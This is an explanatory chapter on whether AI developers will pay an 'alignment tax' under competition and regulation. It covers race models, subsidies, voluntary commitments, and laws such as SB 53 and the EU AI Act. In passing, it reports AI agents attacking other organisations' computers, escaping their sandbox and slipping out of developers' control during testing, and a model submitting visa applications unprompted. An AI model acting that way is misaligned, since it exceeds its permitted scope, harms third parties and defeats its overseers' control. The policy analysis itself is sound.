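20 million / 8.2 billion = 0.0024, or about 0.24 percentage points

To be justified, a one-year delay has to remove about 1/200 of the risk of everyone dying if that risk starts at 50%, or about 1/20 if it starts at 5%. If the risk starts below 0.24%, no amount of safety progress could justify the delay on these terms.

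The 20 million figure is an assumption, about a third of the people who die each year. If AI would have prevented all 62 million deaths, the threshold would be 0.76 points. But AI can save those people only if it doesn't cause a catastrophe. With a 20% chance of catastrophe, a year's delay would lose 16 million lives on average instead of 20 million, and the threshold would fall to 0.2 points.

Counting lives also treats a death at 85 the same as a death at five. If AI would have given each person it saved another ten years, while a catastrophe would take 40 years from each of its victims, the threshold would fall to about 0.06 points. But if AI would let everyone live for centuries, both groups would lose about the same number of years per person, and the threshold would return to 0.24.

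The case for delay is much stronger if future generations count, because extinction would prevent them from ever living, while a delay would only make them wait for the benefits of AI. But a delay would still have to reduce the risk from AI by some minimum amount to be worthwhile, because nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy civilisation in the meantime, and safe superintelligence might help prevent that. Carlsmith puts these other risks at about 0.1% a year, so even someone who cared only about the long-term future would want a year's delay to cut the risk from AI by at least 0.1 percentage points. He thinks the minimum is between 0.1 and 1 point a year, depending on how much weight living people get. He expects the reduction from delay to be well above that for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

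The calculation also leaves out futures in which people survive but lose control of AI, or live under a ruler who controls it. A delay might prevent such a future, or help bring it about if enforcing the delay required a global authority that nobody could remove. A delay could also let a careless rival take the lead. If that raised the chance of everyone dying by 0.3 points, a year's delay would have to lower it by 0.54 points in other ways to break even.

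## Will competing developers pay for safety?

A safeguard or a delay can benefit the world overall and still hurt the company that adopts it. Suppose the developer of Larch, the imaginary model from earlier sections, could release it in month 12, and its only rival could release an equally good model in month 13. Three months of alignment work would delay Larch until month 15, two months after the rival's release. If the first company to release wins most of the customers, Larch's developer could lose the market because of this modest alignment tax.

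If both companies did the work, Larch's developer would keep its one-month lead and both models would be safer. But each company would gain by skipping the work, whatever the other did, so both might skip it.

### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of this problem. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

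- Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution).
- The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. The AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds. The number *e* measures hostility. At 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

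The model's solution is an equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. If the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is:

*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1

Δ is the winner's lead in capability over the second team. The formula gives the most precautions the winner can take without tempting the second team to overtake it.

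Suppose Larch's developer has a capability of 0.9, its rival has 0.7, and the hostility between them is 0.5. Each developer's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the higher score wins. If both take every precaution, which is a safety level of 1, Larch's developer wins with a score of −0.1 against −0.3, there is no disaster, and the rival's payoff is 0.5. But if the rival lowers its safety level to just under 0.8, it wins the race and its average payoff rises to nearly 0.8. Larch's developer can win again by lowering its own level, the rival can respond the same way, and so on.

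The cuts stop when Larch's developer has lowered its safety level to 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4, and the rival has lowered its own to 0.2. The rival's average payoff is then 0.2 whether it lets Larch's developer win (0.4 × 0.5) or barely overtakes it, so it has no reason to go lower. Larch's developer wins, with a 60% chance of disaster. Its average payoff has fallen from 1 to 0.4 and its rival's from 0.5 to 0.2, so racing has made both worse off. With a lead of only 0.1, the chance of disaster would be 80%. With a lead of 0.5, Larch's developer could take every precaution and still win.

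### Why more teams and more knowledge can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know even that. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| Hostility | Teams | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
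| 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race closer. With two teams, the average gap between first and second place is a third of µ, but with five it is a sixth. Hostility between teams raises the risk because a team that hates losing will accept more danger to win.

Knowing how capable each team is can discourage precautions. If a leader knows its rival is just behind, it can see that a few extra precautions could make it lose the race. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability can't tell whether the race is close, so it has no particular reason to think that cutting corners will decide the result.

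However, extra teams make the race safer when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. With µ at 6 and hostility at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one. Full knowledge can also be safer than each team knowing only its own capability, when skill and hostility are both low.

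These results depend on strong assumptions, three of which probably make the model too pessimistic about today's companies. In the model, the winner takes everything, whereas several real companies sell similar AI systems at the same time. The race happens once, so nobody learns from a small accident before causing a large one. Every precaution also slows a team down. But the teams know exactly how much risk they are taking, and a real company that underestimated the danger would take even fewer precautions than the formula predicts.

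Dario Amodei's plan to put outside evaluators inside every frontier developer would have them check precautions as well as capabilities. The finding about knowledge concerns only rivals' capabilities, so it counts against his plan less than it might seem to. A company that can see its rival taking precautions has less reason to fear that it is the only one taking them. Armstrong and colleagues themselves suggest that friendlier teams could agree to take more precautions than they would in equilibrium, and note that secrecy makes such agreements harder. Later work by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that revealing capabilities usually reduces the risk, except in a very hostile race in which cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

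### When cheaper computing makes AI safer

Governments and cloud companies can influence a race by changing the price of computing. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers that buy computing and divide it between performance and safety:

performance = *B* × (computing for performance)^β

safety = *A* × (computing for safety)^α / performance^θ

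Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 10% risk of disaster. *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer's spending is, while α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing. The safety tax, θ, measures how much harder the system becomes to keep safe as its performance improves. A developer's chance of winning is its share of all the developers' combined performance, so the best one doesn't always win.

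For identical developers, cheaper computing lowers the risk if θ is below α/β and raises it if θ is above. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, the risk starts at 10%, and a fall in price leads every developer to use four times as much computing for both safety and performance. Performance doubles. If θ is 0.5, the odds of avoiding disaster rise from 9 to 1 to about 12.7 to 1, and the risk falls to 7%. If θ is 2, the odds fall to 4.5 to 1 and the risk rises to 18%, even though they use four times as much computing for safety.

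Nobody has measured θ for very powerful systems. Jensen and colleagues cite Anthropic's early finding that helpfulness and harmlessness both improved with model size, which suggests a low value. But more capable models have recently become harder for people to monitor, which suggests a higher value, at least for monitoring.

A government could also subsidise computing for only one developer. If the subsidy is large enough, the others can no longer compete, and the favoured developer can spend heavily on safety without fear of losing. In the model, this can make the risk as low as the government likes, but only if the company has no other reason to want better performance sooner. The subsidy would also give one company control of the most powerful AI.

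Smaller subsidies can backfire, so giving money or chips to the most responsible developer may not make AI safer. If Larch's developer takes safety somewhat more seriously than its rival and gets cheaper computing, the rival may cut corners to keep up, and the extra danger can outweigh any precautions that Larch's developer adds. Subsidising the more careful developer is reliably better than subsidising its rival only when the rival thinks safety is far easier than the careful developer does and only the winner can cause a disaster. Jensen and colleagues did not prove these claims, but tested them by solving the model for many combinations of numbers, mostly with two developers.

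### If customers reward safety

Competing developers are more likely to pay for safety if safe systems sell better. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. In such a market, θ is low or negative, and competition doesn't force developers to choose between safety and performance.

A small change to the race model shows how much this could help. Suppose the extra customers attracted by each precaution pay for enough computing to make up half of the lost speed, both for Larch's developer and for its rival. Each precaution then slows them half as much, and the leader's safety level becomes Δ / (0.5 × *e*). In the earlier example, it doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 20%. If customers made up at least 60% of the lost speed, Larch's developer could take every precaution without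 falling behind.

Like the race to the top, however, competition for customers encourages only the safety work that people can see. It can lead companies to invest in visible reliability while neglecting less visible alignment work, which is one reason their public promises matter.

### What companies promised the White House in 2023

In 2023, the Biden administration secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined the following year. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and protect model weights from theft.

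*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and checks each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The six highest-scoring companies, all with at least 60%, were members of the Frontier Model Forum, a safety group formed by leading AI companies.

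Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, with an average of 17% and zeros for 11 of the 16. Strong security is expensive and attracts few customers, so this is roughly what one would expect from a race model. But the scores measure only what companies disclosed. A company may have good reasons not to describe its defences, and the companies had not promised to publish the evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting. Some signatories also built few models of their own and had little to protect.

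A more basic problem Wang and colleagues found was that the White House had created no way to check whether companies were keeping their promises. Even a high score doesn't show that a promise changed anything, because a company might have done the same work without it. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, publicly verifiable and suited to each company's role.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

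In 2023, OpenAI promised its superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had at the time, spread over four years. The promise was more precise than most, and it was an unusually direct offer to accept a large alignment tax.

People who spoke to Fortune in May 2024, when OpenAI was dissolving the team, said that the team's computing budget never came close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

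The wording gave OpenAI some flexibility. The four years were not over, and the company hadn't set out how much computing the team should get each year. The pledge would also have become easier to meet over time, because it covered only the computing OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's total had tripled every year (an invented rate), the promised amount would have been less than 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two. OpenAI's difficulty in providing even this suggests that immediate needs for chips, to train new models and serve customers, took priority over research that might not be useful for years.

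### Anthropic's revised policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. The company committed to stop training more capable models if it couldn't put those safeguards in place. In February 2026, it replaced that commitment with a weaker one, to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

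The company's main reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping wouldn't help anyone if rivals kept going. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to study the most capable models. It also said that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company could hardly meet the highest security standards without help.

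The revised policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company also promised to publish a safety roadmap and regular risk reports.

The new condition closely resembles the formula in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a developer can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. Anthropic's reasoning about the incentives is sound. But the old promise was supposed to hold under competitive pressure, and the company withdrew it when that pressure grew. Rivals now have less reason to expect that Anthropic will stop, and a similar promise from another company would probably be revised in the same circumstances.

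Anthropic still made sacrifices for safety after weakening the promise. Nine months later, it announced its six-week delay to pretraining, although no rival had agreed to do the same.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a new voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which made commitments in 2023, did not sign.

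*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models. The companies set dates for these checks when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post).

| Layer | What it does | Date |
|---|---|---|
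| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and keep them from hacking or entering other systems | Plan by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assesses the controls independently | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receives reports from the teams and auditors and oversees repairs | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

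The four layers partly answer the criticism of the 2023 commitments, because someone now has to check the companies' work. But the auditors report to the company's board, and nobody is required to publish their findings. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline. The choice of auditor also matters. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of an auditing firm argues that the clause on outside assessment contains a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Her question is a good one, although she has a commercial interest in stricter rules because her firm sells this kind of assessment.

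The Accord creates no new legal requirements, though it leaves open the possibility of later laws. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that there is no clear penalty for missing a deadline, and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls must cover. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the agreement only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, welcomed it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

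The government has since put some pressure on the signatories. In October, the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force's first action came after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. Apart from Anthropic's embedded evaluators, which the company had promised before the Accord, the main step so far has been to agree on the dates, none of which has passed.

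Even if every company meets every deadline, the Accord will impose only a small part of the alignment tax. Hiring an auditor costs far less than delaying a model, and the signatories haven't agreed to limit how fast they develop AI. Such a limit would be much harder to negotiate. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Sam Altman described to OpenAI's employees three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, and predicts that getting all frontier developers to agree will be difficult.

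### How well the models fit

The record supports the models' main result, that competition leads developers to weaken expensive precautions. Anthropic cited its rivals' behaviour as a reason for dropping its promise to stop. OpenAI promised its safety researchers a fixed amount of computing power but reportedly didn't deliver it. Competition may also partly explain why OpenAI cut its safety testing from months to days in 2025.

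The pauses of 2026 fit the race model less well. OpenAI twice stopped training and Anthropic postponed it, although the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and the formula predicts almost no precautions in a race that close. Real companies have reasons to take precautions that the model leaves out. OpenAI's agents had already attacked other organisations' computers, so the company could expect to suffer for any further accidents long before a final disaster. Companies may also spend money on safety to keep customers' trust or to avoid stricter laws.

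These sacrifices were also small compared with the year or two of delay that Amodei hopes for. In the worked example, Larch's developer still took 40% of the possible precautions, which was far from enough. A company can therefore make real sacrifices for safety and still avoid most of the alignment tax.

A better test would be to follow one company's precautions as its lead changes. If the race model is right, the company should test for less time and delay less often when a rival catches up. If customers or investors are paying for its caution, its behaviour should hardly change. The Accord's auditors could collect this evidence, but outsiders would see it only if the companies let the auditors publish it.

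## Will regulation be followed?

A developer that skips precautions can gain on its rivals, and legal fines can offset some of that advantage. Whether developers obey the law depends largely on how the expected punishment compares with the alignment tax. The fines in today's AI laws are probably large enough to make companies publish safety plans, but too small to make them accept a long delay.

### When complying is cheaper

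The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people break a rule when they expect to gain more from breaking it than the punishment will cost them. By this reasoning, a company that cares only about money complies whenever:

*C* < *p* × (*F* + *L*)

*C* is the cost of complying, *p* is the chance that a regulator catches a violation, *F* is the fine, and *L* is the business the company loses once its customers find out. *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, a guide from the law firm Steptoe, mentions lost goodwill alongside fines as a risk of breaking California's AI law.

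Suppose the developer of Larch, the imaginary model from earlier sections, has revenue of $10 billion a year. If it breaks a law, it has a 50% chance of getting caught, and would then lose $100 million of business. European law also allows a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or $300 million here. With the maximum fine, a violation would cost the developer $200 million on average. It would spend $40 million on alignment work to avoid that, but it wouldn't accept a three-month delay that cost $1 billion.

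California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so a single violation there would cost the developer $50.5 million on average. The developer would still do the $40 million of work, but only because it feared losing customers. If customers didn't care, breaking the law would cost it $500,000 on average.

A fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about 11 days' revenue. A company that delays a new model for six weeks keeps selling its existing ones, so it might lose a quarter of its revenue for those weeks, which is also about 11 days' worth. Larch's developer takes in $1 million every 53 minutes.

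### What the formula leaves out

The chance that a regulator learns of an incident depends partly on the company's own monitoring, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it. Better monitoring would help, but it would also give a regulator more evidence against the company, so a law that punishes every incident harshly could discourage companies from monitoring.

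A company can also slow an investigation. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General, as Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*.

The cost of complying also depends on what rivals do. Suppose a violation costs Larch's developer $200 million on average and the alignment work costs $40 million. If the developer does the work while its rival skips it and releases sooner, the developer also loses $300 million in sales. If it expects the rival to obey, complying costs $40 million, so it complies. If it expects the rival to cheat, complying costs $340 million, so it cheats too. A regulator therefore has to persuade each company that its competitors are obeying. A company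 may also sincerely want a law to require precautions that it wouldn't take alone.

Finally, fines deter less when the possible harm is very large. A company can't pay more than it owns, so a fine gives it no extra financial reason to avoid a disaster ten times worse than one that would already bankrupt it. If the disaster is bad enough, there may be no regulator left to collect the fine. These are reasons to have laws that stop a dangerous model before it causes harm.

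### Three laws for frontier models

| Law | Main duties of the largest developers | Start date | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Document models, and assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable ones | August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
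| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety plan, follow it and report safety incidents | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

#### California

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. These are foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

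In California, developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. They can't retaliate against employees who report catastrophic risks. Only the Attorney General can sue for fines, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025).

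Each company writes its own plan, so it can keep the cost of complying low. It also has a reason to promise less, because each promise is one it could break. Some companies have been promising less anyway. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause at certain danger levels. Anthropic's stated reason was mainly competition, not SB 53.

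An early dispute over SB 53 came in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI's own plan required special safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level, and that the company hadn't put them in place. OpenAI replied that the plan required them only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and its tests suggested that this one couldn't (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

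OpenAI conceded that its wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure such independence. OpenAI had written the rule, interpreted it, and run the tests that determined whether it applied. A bigger fine would do little about this, because it wouldn't deter a company that believes it is complying. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The Hugging Face attack exposed a wider gap in the law. KQED explains that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, because it requires reports only of incidents that injure people or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

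In August, OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap, although it had opposed the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models in training and testing for attempts to break through other organisations' security and expose confidential information. OpenAI had announced its own expanded monitoring three days earlier, so the amendment might have cost it little extra while making its rivals pay for similar monitoring.

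California has since sued OpenAI, but the front page of its complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit on 16 November. His office had earlier announced a demand for more information in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own policies, misled the public about its safeguards, and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI company has identified.

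Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop its risky practices as well as pay. An order to stop could cost the company far more than SB 53's maximum fine, especially if it interrupted training.

Others are using general laws in the same way. In August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in 14 other states told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. They asked it to stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could do so responsibly. In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

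A company that considered only SB 53 would underestimate the punishment for carelessness, because general laws also apply. But those laws don't specify which precautions are enough, and cases under them could take years.

#### Europe

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them and require a company to reduce a risk, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Act also lets the Commission order a company to withdraw a model from the European market.

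The threat of withdrawal may matter more than the fine. If Larch's developer made a fifth of its revenue in Europe, 55 days without European sales would cost as much as the maximum fine, and a withdrawal could last much longer.

To help companies meet these duties, the Commission arranged a voluntary code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainties and measures that its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*.

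Meta refused to sign, but it must still obey the law and show in some other way that it complies. Outsiders can therefore use the list of signatures to see which companies accept the Commission's detailed interpretation of the Act, but not which ones obey it. There is still little evidence on compliance, because the AI Office has had its enforcement powers for only four months and companies have until August 2027 to make models already on sale in August 2025 comply.

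### What compliance costs

The best-known estimates for the AI Act cover high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, not general-purpose models. In 2021, the European Commission estimated that complying would add €6,000–7,000 to the cost of a €170,000 high-risk system, and that verification might add another €3,000–7,500. Together, that is about 5–9% of the system's cost.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the law, estimated that it would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the study behind that figure objected that the think tank had applied their worst case too widely. That case assumed a company was not already doing any of the required work.

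For a frontier developer, disclosure should cost a much smaller share of revenue. If Larch's developer assigned 20 people to SB 53 full time, at $500,000 a year each, the total would be $10 million, or 0.1% of its revenue. The safeguards in its plan could cost far more, but SB 53 lets the company choose most of them.

Given these numbers, it is unsurprising that companies publish safety plans. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among lawmakers on requiring companies to publish them. Such plans can help outsiders notice when a company breaks a promise, but the company can still take a serious risk that it has disclosed accurately.

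### Changing a rule instead of breaking it

A company that dislikes a law can try to weaken it, delay it or overturn it in court. Any of these may be less risky than breaking it.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have let the Attorney General sue over a violation of any provision, according to Ifrah Law's *New Laws for AI Developers*. SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry, according to Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025).

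New York's law also became milder. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. Amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 brought it closer to SB 53 and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*, cut the maximum fines by 90%. The original maximums were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one.

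No company has yet had to comply with the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Act may later require more of companies, because its amendments let the state's financial regulator write further rules.

The EU kept its rules for general-purpose models but postponed those for high-risk systems. The high-risk rules now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for systems inside products that other EU rules already cover, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The first date is a delay of 16 months and the second a delay of a year.

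Even a law that only requires disclosure can provoke resistance. xAI sued over a separate California law that requires companies to disclose information about their training data, arguing that the law would destroy trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The American Bazaar reports that a judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Writing the disclosure might cost xAI very little, but the total cost could be high if competitors could use it to copy a model.

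In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impeded a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order adds to the uncertainty about whether state laws will last, so companies have less reason to spend money on complying with them.

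The compliance record is hard to interpret because the laws now in force are largely those that companies could tolerate or had failed to stop. Companies' obeying these laws wouldn't show that they would obey one requiring a year's delay.

The incidents of 2026 have made California more willing to add rules. On 9 September, Newsom signed two laws on independent AI auditors. Those who carry out audits required by state law will have to register with the state by 2029. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, warned that they would add to a patchwork of standards. Newsom then ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

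### Bills that could stop or slow a model

Three proposals before Congress go much further than SB 53. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, a power similar to one that Amodei wants in federal law. None has passed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*:

- **FRONTIER Act.** Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill has no binding federal safety standards. Independent organisations would evaluate the models.
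- **MONITOR Act.** Under Senator Adam Schiff's bill, developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would again do the testing.
- **SAFE AI Act.** This discussion draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against other people.

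The SAFE AI Act is the only one that deals directly with the pace of development. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to limit how fast they increase their models' capabilities or the resources they use to develop them. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

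None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. The Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the original FRONTIER Act, from July, aimed to set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state ones.

These powers would be most useful where the alignment tax is high. Suppose Larch's developer could gain $5 billion by breaking a limit on growth. A fine of 3% of annual turnover would take back only $300 million, even if the developer was certain to get caught. To deter it, the fine and lost business together would have to exceed half its annual turnover. An evaluator inside the company might see the forbidden training run begin and have the government stop it before the developer had gained much.

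A ban on release would be fairly easy to enforce, because a company can't sell a model to millions of people in secret. But it wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI never intended to release the research prototype mainly responsible for it. Limits on internal use are harder to check. A company could describe capability research as safety work, or move computing from one large project to many small ones. The evaluators would therefore need technical skill and broad access.

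The more such rules cost, the harder companies will probably fight them. Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has any Republican support, from one backer. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts under it almost immediately, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would apply from about July 2028. By then, if the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, AI may already be able to replace the best human AI researchers.

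### Lessons from the ozone layer

People often cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987 as an example of a safety rule that countries obeyed. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans and were destroying the ozone layer. Countries first agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, then strengthened the treaty to phase out almost all use. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

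Affordable substitutes were a large part of this success. Some electronics companies even saved money by cleaning circuit boards without CFCs or by skipping the cleaning, which is the equivalent of a negative alignment tax. But in 1987, chemical companies hadn't developed good substitutes for every use. The treaty helped make substitutes affordable by guaranteeing that customers would need them.

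DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, opposed restrictions for years but came to support international limits in 1986. A worldwide rule would bind its competitors and create a market for substitutes it could sell. OpenAI's support for stronger state laws may reflect similarly mixed motives.

Countries had reasons besides cost to comply. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and richer countries helped poorer ones pay for the change.

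Even so, some manufacturers broke the ban. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals, had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, where some factories had been using CFC-11 to make insulating foam because it was cheap. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

A low average cost therefore didn't guarantee that every company would comply, and enforcement depended on scientists who could detect violations in the air. AI inspectors can look for large data centres, but they have no equivalent way to detect a dangerous training method.

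The comparison with the ozone treaty is most useful for safeguards that can become cheaper while leaving the product nearly unchanged, such as Anthropic's filters, whose compute overhead fell from 23.7% to about 1%. A refrigerator with a new coolant keeps food just as cold, but no substitute can give a company the more powerful model that a capability limit forbids. The treaty is therefore much weaker evidence about slowing development.

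### Predicted and actual costs

Companies and governments often overestimate what a regulation will cost. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared predictions with later results for 28 rules. The predicted total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only three.

The predictions looked better when judged by the cost of each unit of improvement, such as removing a tonne of pollution. For rules from the US environmental and workplace safety agencies, estimates of this cost were too low about as often as they were too high. Total costs were lower than expected largely because the rules achieved less than expected, in part because some companies didn't fully comply.

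Rules that gave companies a financial incentive and let them choose how to respond did better. Their unit costs were consistently lower than predicted, partly because companies found cheaper methods that nobody had anticipated. An AI law might get the same benefit by requiring a measurable result, such as catching a given share of unauthorised actions, and leaving developers to find the cheapest way to achieve it. But regulators would need a test that companies couldn't cheat, and alignment researchers don't yet have one for the most serious risks.

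Developers may likewise be overstating the cost of AI regulation. But if a future waiting period seems to cost them almost nothing, regulators should check whether they waited.
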